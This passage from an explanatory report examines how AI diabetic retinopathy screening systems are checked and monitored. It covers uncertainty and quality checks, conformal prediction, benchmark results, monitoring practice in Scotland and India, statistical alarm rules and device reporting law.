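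The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction, so a typical photograph has a small distance. The developer might set the limit on this distance so that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed it.

The third check measures uncertainty. Several networks each estimate the probability of referable disease, $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The system averages them and computes the entropy of the average:

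$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the average is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If the entropy exceeds the limit, a person reads the photograph.

The next table shows what happens to four invented photographs in a system that requires a quality score of at least 0.80, a distance of at most 0.25 and an entropy of at most 0.50.

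| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Distance from training photographs | 0.12 | — | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Three networks' estimates | 2%, 3%, 4% | — | — | 10%, 35%, 75% |
| Average | 3% | — | — | 40% |
| Entropy | 0.19 | — | — | 0.97 |
| Result | Accepted: no referable disease | Refused: take it again | Refused: unfamiliar image | Referred to a person |

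With only two possible answers, an entropy limit of 0.50 refers every photograph whose average score lies between 11% and 89%. If people also read all the positive results, only photographs below 11% go unread. The rule then has the same effect as lowering the operating threshold to 11%, and it can outperform a single network with a lower threshold only if averaging several networks improves the score.

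Developers can also measure how much the networks disagree, by subtracting their average individual entropy from the entropy of the average:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)$$

For photograph D, the disagreement is 0.97 − 0.74, or 0.23. If all three networks had estimated 40%, the entropy would still be 0.97 but the disagreement would be zero. In principle, this measure separates photographs that are hard for every network from those on which the networks have learned different things.

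### The 2021 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to pick out the photographs that a person should read. They first presented the benchmark in 2021, and the results are for models of that time, all based on the ResNet-50 network. They defined referable disease as moderate or worse retinopathy.

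The first task changes the country and the dataset. The researchers trained the networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection, then tested them on 42,670 others from EyePACS and 2,929 from APTOS, which has Indian patients, different cameras and noisier images. The second task changes the severity of disease. The researchers removed all severe and proliferative cases from the training set, leaving 33,545 photographs, and tested the networks on 3,524 photographs of such cases.

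The simplest method was a single ordinary network. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a network and averages several predictions. Four variational methods learn a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights instead of a single value. The researchers also combined three networks of each type into an ensemble. For each method, they ranked the test photographs by uncertainty, measured as entropy, assumed that an expert would read the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest.

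| Accuracy on the photographs left to the software | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Three ordinary networks | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Three dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Three variational networks (mean-field) | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

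On the US photographs, the single network made about 4,860 mistakes, and referring half the photographs to an expert would have covered about 82% of them. On the Indian photographs, referring half would have covered only about 55% of the mistakes, and referring 70% would have covered 68%, about the same as referring a random 70%.

The usual accuracy measures did not reveal this. Before any referral, the single network's AUC was higher on the Indian photographs (92.2%) than on the US ones (87.4%). Nearly all the methods met the English standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout methods met it on the US ones. A developer who looked only at the ROC curve could have concluded that the system, including its uncertainty rule, was ready for use in India.

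Entropy was also a poor sign that a photograph came from an unfamiliar source. In randomly chosen pairs of one US and one Indian photograph, the single network's entropy was higher for the Indian one only 38% of the time. The best method reached 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The severity task went better. Every photograph in the shifted set showed referable disease, so accuracy there is the same as sensitivity. The single network missed about 900 of the 3,524 photographs, and would still have wrongly cleared about 120 after an expert had read the half with the most uncertain predictions. The number wrongly cleared after this review was about nine with dropout and about 700 with one of the variational methods, so the choice of method mattered a great deal.

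But these figures come from ranking the severe photographs only against one another, whereas a clinic would apply the same uncertainty limit to all patients. More often than not, the single network was slightly less uncertain about severe photographs than about ordinary ones, so a limit that referred half of all patients might refer fewer than half of the severe cases.

Accuracy and the uncertainty estimates both improved in India when Band and colleagues used a few hundred Indian photographs to help choose the networks' settings, without training the networks on them.

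*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty measures for more recent models on 242,000 photographs covering three eye diseases. If at most 5% of its results could be wrong, the software could assess no more than 6.0% of the retinopathy photographs without a human reader, whichever method it used. With one method, it could assess 61% of the glaucoma photographs under the same limit.

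The retinopathy classifiers in that study were weak, with AUCs of about 0.8, and a better one could keep more images. The researchers had trained only the last layer of each network, so the five members of each ensemble shared all their earlier layers and probably many mistakes. This may be why the spread of the five predictions was worse at ranking errors than a single network's probability in all nine combinations of disease and model.

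### Unfamiliar images and other eye diseases

Rejecting images that aren't fundus photographs is close to a solved problem. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, compared a neural network with a simpler program that checks 39 features, such as whether the image is round and has dark corners. At their best settings, both classified at least 99.9% of 15,234 test images correctly. The simpler program took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

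Only 597 of those test images were fundus photographs. An accuracy of 99.9% allows about 15 mistakes, and if all 15 were wrongly refused fundus photographs, the false refusal rate would be 2.5%. The paper also lists the two sources of non-fundus test images, skin photographs and endoscopy, among its training sources. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the detector handles kinds of image it was not trained on.

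A photograph of the right kind that shows a disease the system does not cover is a harder case. *Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (2025) describes a test set built for this purpose, with 7,257 photographs of 49 diseases absent from the system's reference collection and 1,066 photographs of poor quality. The researchers chose the confidence threshold in advance, on separate images, by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

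Unfamiliar diseases are rarer in a screening clinic than in a test set like this one, so a larger share of refusals in the clinic would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have an eye disease absent from the classifier's training data, and a detector refuses 90% of those patients and 10% of everyone else. It would refuse 90 people with the unfamiliar disease and 990 without it. Cutting the false refusal rate to 1% would reduce the 990 to 99, but the detector would usually miss more of the 100 with the disease.

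Researchers also have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. *MARVEL* (2026) treats diabetic retinopathy as a known disease and vitreous haemorrhage, bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, as an unfamiliar one. But proliferative retinopathy can cause vitreous haemorrhage, so an "unfamiliar" result in a retinopathy programme could mean advanced diabetic disease. A clinic should not simply invite that patient back next year.

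### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single grade with a set of plausible grades. The developer takes $n$ graded photographs that the network has not trained on. For each one, the score $s_i$ is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true grade, so a high score means that the network did badly. Sorting the scores and taking number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom gives a cut-off, $\hat q$. For a new photograph $x$, the set contains every grade $y$ whose predicted probability $\pi_y(x)$ is high enough:

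$$C(x)=\{y : 1-\pi_y(x)\le \hat q\}$$

With 366 photographs and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cut-off is the 331st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every grade with a probability of at least 15%. If a patient's probabilities, from no retinopathy to proliferative retinopathy, are 5%, 10%, 50%, 30% and 5%, the set is "moderate or severe".

The method guarantees that

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

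where $X$ is a new photograph and $Y$ its true grade. This holds however poor the network is, although a poor network produces large sets. It requires the new photograph and the $n$ earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same clinic.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of them had severe retinopathy, the sets could leave out the true grade for every one of those patients and still be right 95% of the time.

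The guarantee does not hold for images from a new camera. If the camera makes the network give lower probabilities to the true grades, more scores will exceed the old cut-off, and the calculation will not reveal the change. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) measured this effect in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. They trained networks and set the cut-offs on APTOS, then applied both to 455 photographs from IDRiD, another Indian dataset. The results below are for one network, EfficientNet-B0, with a target of 90%.

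| Way of forming the set | True grade included, APTOS | True grade included, IDRiD | Severe cases only, IDRiD | Average grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets (the rule above) | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| Adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.6 |
| Adaptive, with a penalty for large sets | 91.7% | 66.9% | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| Adjacent grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.9 |

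Severe disease made up about 5% of the APTOS training photographs and 18% of IDRiD, so part of the overall fall comes from IDRiD's larger share of the cases the network handled worst. On the French dataset Messidor-2, with a different network, the adaptive method included the true grade only 63% of the time.

Not all of these failures would cause a missed referral. A patient with severe retinopathy whose set contains only "moderate" gets the wrong grade but still sees a specialist. Hasan and colleagues suggest referring anyone whose set reaches a chosen grade, but large sets make this rule less selective. With another network and a 95% target, the adjacent-grades method included the true grade for 94.5% of severe cases, but its sets averaged three of the five grades. Any three adjacent grades include moderate disease, so a programme that referred from moderate upwards would refer everyone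 with a three-grade set.

Setting the cut-off on photographs from the same source as the test photographs works much better. When Jebeli and colleagues did this, the sets included the true answer 86% to 95% of the time across their three diseases, against a target of 90%. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ahamed, Amireskandari and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 86.8% to 90.4% for ten retinopathy models with the same target. That study used 501 test photographs, so chance could explain most of the shortfall.

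Training on artificially altered photographs should not break the guarantee, though Ahamed and colleagues also worry that it could. The guarantee holds for any network that is fixed before the cut-off is set, provided that the developer sets the cut-off using unaltered photographs.

A programme may care less about the exact grade than about whether someone with severe disease is sent home. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore tested how often a rule chose a harmful action for severe cases. In their retinopathy task, this meant routine rescreening for a patient with severe or proliferative disease. Across retinopathy, skin lesions and chest X-rays, they never had enough evidence to certify a rate below 1%.

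The arithmetic explains why. Even if a rule makes no mistakes on $n$ severe cases, the developer can certify a rate below $\delta$, with a chance of at most $\eta$ of being wrong, only if

$$(1-\delta)^n\le\eta$$

For $\delta = 1\%$ and $\eta = 5\%$, this takes 299 severe cases with no mistakes. Trying many rules and keeping the best requires a much smaller $\eta$. At the $\eta$ Li and Yu used for their skin-lesion task, the number rises to about 1,000.

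### Confident mistakes and shared blind spots

If three networks each give an eye with severe disease a 2% chance of disease, the entropy is 0.14, lower than for photograph A in the earlier example. With a limit strict enough to catch this mistake, the system would also refer a large share of healthy patients. In the severity task of the 2021 benchmark, the single network and two of the variational methods made many mistakes with low uncertainty, including missed disease.

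Checks built from the same data can fail together. A distance detector that uses the disease classifier's own features will miss whatever the classifier has learned to ignore. For instance, training a network only to grade retinopathy does not require it to preserve signs of an unrelated disease, so an eye with that disease may have ordinary features. Similarly, if the quality classifier and the disease classifier were both trained on images from one camera, an image with a reflection peculiar to another camera might pass the quality check and then be misclassified.

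Developers can reduce the overlap by training the quality check on photographs from other cameras and hospitals. They can also test the checks on photographs that the disease classifier got wrong, since the checks are meant to catch those. Even with both steps, people need to re-read some of the accepted photographs.

The chance of a wrong refusal also grows with the number of photographs per patient. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of good photographs and a patient needs four, about 8% of patients will have at least one refused, assuming the refusals are independent. Somebody then has to retake the photograph, read it or examine the eye, and the refusals in Thai clinics showed how hard this can be on patients.

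Published work offers limited help with these practical questions. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of AI in working systems, covering many fields besides medicine, and found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests under realistic conditions.

### What a developer has to test before use

The sensitivity that matters is that of the classifier, its checks and the people behind them together. Let $r$ be the share of people with referable disease whom the checks send to a person, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity among the rest, and $h$ the share of those sent whose disease someone then finds. The sensitivity of the whole arrangement is

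$$S=(1-r)\,s+r\,h$$

Suppose a classifier without checks detects 90% of people with disease. The developer then adds checks that send images from 15% of people with disease to a human reviewer, and the classifier detects 94% of the rest. Later, a new camera produces more doubtful photographs.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with disease sent to a person | 15% | 35% |
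| Sensitivity among accepted patients | 94% | 94% |
| Overall sensitivity if people find 95% of the disease sent to them | 94% | 94% |
| Overall sensitivity if they find only 50%, because many patients miss the appointment | 87% | 79% |

A study that reported only the second row would find no difference between the cameras. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, measured accuracy this way, excluding photographs that human graders had judged ungradable. In the last row, the old camera's results are worse with the checks than without them. The checks help only if people find a larger share of the disease in the photographs sent to them than the classifier would, and on the old camera the classifier would find about 67%.

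The developer should finalize all the limits first, then use new patients to measure sensitivity and the share of patients sent to a person, both overall and by camera and patient group. Age is especially important because older people will probably account for many of the refusals. Even if only 10% of all patients are sent to a person, the share could be 30% among people over 75.

Measuring the share sent to a person takes little work, since nobody has to grade the photographs. If the true rate is about 15%, 400 patients per camera are enough to estimate it to within 3.5 percentage points. Measuring sensitivity takes far more work, because people must also grade the photographs that the system accepted.

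## Monitoring results over time: Scotland and India

Checks on single photographs can hold back doubtful results, but counting the mistakes that still get through requires following the results over months and years. Scotland has used automated grading across its national programme for more than a decade. In India, Google and its partners have had experts re-grade a small random sample of their classifier's results about once a quarter.

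### What Scotland's software may clear

Scotland's system, iGradingM, analyses each patient's photographs first. If it finds them gradable and free of retinopathy, the patient returns to routine screening, and no person reads the photographs unless they are selected for a quality check. A human grader reads all the others and passes abnormal or ungradable ones to more senior graders. According to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), the software clears about 40% of patients. WHO says the system was introduced in 2012, while Macdonald and colleagues say 2011.

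*Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025) sets the next visit at 12 months after a clear result, or 24 months after two clear results in a row. People with mild retinopathy also return at 12 months, so if the software misses a patient's first microaneurysm, their next visit is delayed by at most a year. Missing referable disease is much worse. For retinopathy, Scotland refers patients with four or more blot haemorrhages in both the upper and lower halves of the retina, certain vessel changes, or active proliferative disease.

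Official documents classify this software differently. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, with rules programmed by hand, whereas the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review calls it machine learning. Its evaluators say it uses a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. Both labels are probably partly right, because people chose the signs to look for and the software learned to separate the cases. It is not a modern deep network, so its record provides little evidence of how one would behave over ten years.

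Before the launch, the Scottish programme asked for an audit of the software, which checks image quality and detects microaneurysms and small haemorrhages. In *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues tested it on an unselected population from two regional programmes. It flagged all 180 patients with proliferative disease, all 324 with referable background retinopathy and 1,099 of 1,130 with referable maculopathy (97.3%). With no misses among 180 patients, the true miss rate for proliferative disease could still be about 2%. The software also flagged 1,824 of 1,827 patients with ungradable images, while most of the newer systems in the London comparison flagged a much smaller share.

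### The 2024 evaluation

A later study tested iGradingM on photographs from the programme's quality exercises. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists had decided the correct answer for each photograph by majority. Many of the cases were difficult. A positive meant any retinopathy or an ungradable photograph. The counts are in the UK National Screening Committee's review.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
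|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 542 of 583 (93.0%) | 99 of 160 (61.9%) |
| Programme's final grade, after human grading | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 144 of 160 (90.0%) |
| Human graders in the exercises | 95.8% | 75.3% |

Human graders, who review only the cases iGradingM flags, removed 45 of its 61 false alarms but did not raise sensitivity. They don't see the cases the software clears, so they can't catch the disease it misses, and the whole programme's sensitivity can't exceed the software's.

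The graders in the last row had higher sensitivity than iGradingM, but they knew they were taking a test and may have been more careful than usual. Their figure also pools about 46,000 readings of the same few hundred photographs, so the published interval, 95.6% to 96.0%, is far too narrow. Because the images were chosen to be hard, none of these figures can be used to estimate how much disease the programme misses in routine screening.

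The study's main purpose was to build a replacement. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland’s diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues developed a deep network using images from 179,944 patients screened between 2006 and 2016. On the exercise photographs, it had better specificity than iGradingM or the human graders at the same sensitivity. With routine grades as the reference, it flagged 22,600 of 22,948 cases of referable disease (98.5%) and 89.2% of all retinopathy.

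The new network would send 44% of screening visits to a person, compared with about 60% of patients under iGradingM, according to WHO. That would cut the first human reading by roughly a quarter, although the two figures come from different years. The routine grades for the later years probably have the same bias as London's, because disease that iGradingM missed would count as a false alarm when the new network detected it.

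WHO reported in 2020 that Scotland had begun work on a more advanced grader. There is no public sign that a deep network had replaced iGradingM by late 2026, and the March 2026 review still describes iGradingM as the system in use.

### How Scotland checks it

Twice a year, all graders receive up to 100 images to grade over about a month, and the software grades them too. WHO also mentions continuous internal checks but doesn't describe them. The twice-yearly exercise is a sensible check that the software still works as expected, but it is small. If 75 of the 100 images showed disease and true sensitivity were 93%, the measured sensitivity could be off by about six percentage points either way by chance. The exercise also can't detect a problem with a new camera unless it includes that camera's photographs.

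Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), the current national standards, requires health boards to buy and maintain grading software to national specifications and to take part in external quality assurance. It does not set a minimum sensitivity for the software or the share of cleared patients whose images people must re-read. The programme board keeps its performance indicators in separate documents, which may contain more detailed limits.

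The next test of these arrangements, a change of camera, is under way. In 2025 NHS Highland, which screens just under 23,000 people a year in some of Scotland's most remote areas, bought a new type of portable camera, the DRSPlus. It takes clearer pictures and almost never needs eye drops. A national project is monitoring the new images to update the grading software. Clearer pictures should help, but software tuned on older ones might flag specks that the older images did not show, or score healthy retinas differently.

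### India's quarterly sample

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results of Google's classifier, which had been tested earlier in Thailand. When the paper was published, the classifier had screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The researchers, many of whom worked for Google, believe this is the first large published check of an approved eye-disease AI in routine use.

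About once a quarter, the team drew about 400 images at random from all uses of the classifier. Three US ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each image. The paper covers the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals. It includes one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. These patients were less than 1% of the people screened.

| Disease, among gradable photographs | Cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Cases not referred |
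|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 146 | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 96.4% | 0 |
| Sight-threatening disease: the above or macular oedema | 398 | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) | 94.9% | 3.7%, or about 15 |

The classifier refers anyone with moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema or an ungradable photograph. It graded four of the severe cases as moderate but still referred those patients. The 15 or so patients it failed to refer had macular oedema, which the graders inferred from fatty deposits near the macula. The paper's main results don't report sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy, although moderate retinopathy is the threshold for referral.

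The random sample is the best feature of the study because, unlike the Stanford examinations, it covered positives and negatives alike.

The 0% miss rate comes from only 146 cases, so the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the classifier has led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. In a group of that size, a 2.5% miss rate would mean about 550 missed referrals.

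The researchers also left out the hardest photographs. They dropped images on which the three graders could not reach a consensus and calculated accuracy only on gradable ones. The classifier rejected 21% of photographs as ungradable, and the experts rejected 13%. Among people over 60, the classifier rejected 33%. Patients whose photographs it rejected were referred, but the researchers do not report how many had disease or saw a specialist. The experts looked at one photograph of one eye, so they could not find disease in the other eye or outside the camera's view.

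Brant and colleagues cite worsening performance over time as a reason for monitoring, but they publish a single pooled result for four and a half years. The data could not support a much finer breakdown, because the 146 severe cases work out at about eight per quarter, or three per site. If one clinic's camera had been out of focus for six months, this sample would probably not have revealed it.

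### Watching the flagged and ungradable shares

A programme can follow two figures every week without any expert grading, namely the share of patients the system flags and the share whose photographs it cannot grade. It should split both by site, camera and software version. If the usual share is $p_0$ and a site screens $n$ people a month, a common rule raises an alarm when the monthly share falls outside

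$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Suppose 4% of photographs are usually ungradable. A site with 1,000 patients a month would get an alarm when the share reached about 6%, but a site with 100 patients would not get one until it reached 10%. If the true share doubled to 8%, the large site would almost certainly get an alarm in the first month, while the small site would have only about a 28% chance of getting one each month.

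The flagged share reveals some failures well but is nearly useless for detecting others. For example, a programme that screens 10,000 people a year, 12% of whom have referable disease, flags 20.2% of them if its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90%. If a new camera lowers every score, so that sensitivity drops to 90% and specificity rises to 95%, the flagged share falls to 15.2%, and the programme would usually get an alarm within a month. But if the system becomes worse at detecting subtle disease, with sensitivity down to 90% and specificity unchanged, the share falls only to 19.6%. Chance could easily produce that difference, even over a whole year.

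Comparing the full distribution of scores uses more information. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the scores into bands and compares the share in each band now ($a_i$) with its baseline share ($b_i$):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i-b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

By a widely used rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change. Suppose 60% of patients initially have low scores, 20% have middling scores and 20% score above the operating threshold, and a new camera changes these shares to 68%, 17% and 15%. The index is only 0.03, although the system now flags a quarter fewer people. A programme that relied on this rule would take no action. Programmes should therefore set their own limits and watch scores near the threshold most closely. Users of products that report only categories, such as IDx-DR, can't do this because they don't see the scores.

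A change in the patients can also set off an alarm, so people then need to read some of the photographs to find out what happened.

### Re-reading the photographs that the system clears

In the same programme of 10,000 people, 1,200 have referable disease. At 95% sensitivity, the system misses 60 of them and clears 7,980 people in total. If graders re-read a random 10% of the people cleared (798), they will find about six of the missed cases, assuming they recognise all the disease they see. At 90% sensitivity, the system misses 120 people and graders find about 12 of them.

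Six and 12 are averages, and yearly counts vary enough that the two can be hard to tell apart. When the average is six, about one year in 25 will produce 11 or more by chance. The alarm thresholds in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. A system still at 95% would trigger each alarm about 4% of the time.

| Time spent re-reading 10% | Misses found at 95% sensitivity | Misses found at 90% | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the fall to 90% |
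|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65% |
| 2 years | 12 | 24 | 19 | 87% |
| 3 years | 18 | 36 | 26 | 97% |

So a programme of this size needs about two years to be reasonably sure of detecting the lower sensitivity. By then, the weaker system will have missed 240 people with referable disease, 120 more than it would have at 95% sensitivity.

The number of re-readings determines how much the programme learns, and the programme can choose when to do them. Re-reading every cleared patient for the first three months takes about 2,000 readings, the same as re-reading 10% for two and a half years. It would find about 15 missed cases if sensitivity is 95%, or 30 if it is 90%, with a 92% chance of detecting the difference. Doing most of the re-reading just after a launch, a software update or a change of camera makes sense because sensitivity is most likely to fall then. The programme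 can later drop to a smaller sample.

The re-readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly see referable disease in 1% of the healthy people in the 10% sample, they will report about eight false misses a year alongside the six real ones, so someone more senior has to decide each case before it counts towards an alarm.

### Why small sites must pool their data

A clinic that screens 500 people a year has about 60 with referable disease. At 95% sensitivity, its system misses three of them, and a 10% re-read finds one missed case about every three years. At 90% sensitivity, the system misses six, and the re-read finds one every 20 months. The clinic would need 40 years to reach the 87% chance in the table, but 20 such clinics together would need two years.

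But pooling can hide a failure at one clinic. If sensitivity fell to 60% at one of the 20 and stayed at 95% elsewhere, the group would miss 81 people a year instead of 60, and the sample would find about eight missed cases instead of six. It is better to pool sites that share a likely cause of failure, such as a camera model or software version, and to use each site's flagged and ungradable shares to detect local problems. A clinic with a suspicious change can then re-read the images of all its cleared patients for a few weeks.

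### Tracing diagnoses back

When a patient is diagnosed with proliferative retinopathy, either in hospital or at the next screening visit, programmes can also check the last photographs that the system cleared. If the disease was already visible in them, the system missed it.

This method covers everyone the system cleared, so it may find a rare and dangerous miss that would probably fall outside a 10% sample. Scotland is well placed to use it because general practices and hospitals there share one electronic record for each patient with diabetes, according to WHO. A US clinic whose patients see eye specialists outside its record system would struggle to use it.

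One drawback is that the evidence arrives a year or two after the mistake, and never arrives for patients who don't come back. Another is that a grader who knows that an eye later bled will look harder for early signs. Graders should therefore see the old photographs mixed with those of patients who stayed healthy, without knowing which are which.

### What to settle before launch

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers want continuous monitoring partly because most of these products receive regular updates. A programme needs to agree on the details of monitoring before anyone has a reason to dismiss an alarm.

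| Decision | Example for the programme of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Baseline values | Flagged share of 20.2% and ungradable share of 4%, measured for each camera in a trial run before the results affect care |
| Alarm limits | 11 confirmed misses in a year from a 10% re-read; a monthly share outside the three-standard-deviation range; any missed proliferative case |
| Who acts | A named clinician who can order extra re-reading the same day, and a contact at the manufacturer |
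| When to stop | People read all photographs from a camera whose flagged share has fallen below its limit, until the team has explained the fall |
| When to restart | A full re-read of a set number of cleared patients finds no more misses than expected |

Staff would soon learn to ignore alarms if there were too many. With 45 sites checked monthly, a limit that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would produce 27 false alarms a year, compared with one or two under the three-standard-deviation rule.

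A programme also needs spare graders to be able to stop using the software. If Scotland switched iGradingM off, the first human graders would have to read images from all patients instead of about 60%, an increase of two-thirds. A programme that has let its graders go may be unable to stop, even if its rules require it to.

### Legal duties and incident records

Device law puts most of the duty to monitor on manufacturers. In Great Britain, stronger rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting data on their devices in use, look for trends and report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days. This brings Britain close to the European rules. The British rules apply to medical devices in general and don't prescribe re-reading the images of cleared patients or any other method specific to screening.

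US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but doctors' offices are exempt, even though systems such as IDx-DR are intended for primary care. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to a decline. The request did not impose any new duty on manufacturers.

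Regulators publish incident and recall records, but these are a poor guide to how often a product misses retinopathy, since the manufacturer may never hear of a miss. A product with no reports against it may be safe, or nobody may have checked for missed cases. The records are more useful for finding visible faults, such as software that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient.

AI screening has also been little used in the United States. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 AI eye screenings between 2019 and 2023. If 12% of the people screened had referable disease and the systems detected 87% of those cases, they would have missed about 54 people over five years and across several products.

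Scotland's standards define a screening incident more broadly, as an adverse event that "could have caused, or did result in, harm", so a missed case that a re-reader catches in time could be recorded even though the patient came to no harm. Brant and colleagues recommend that every manufacturer publish its monitoring results, but acknowledge that the work is costly.
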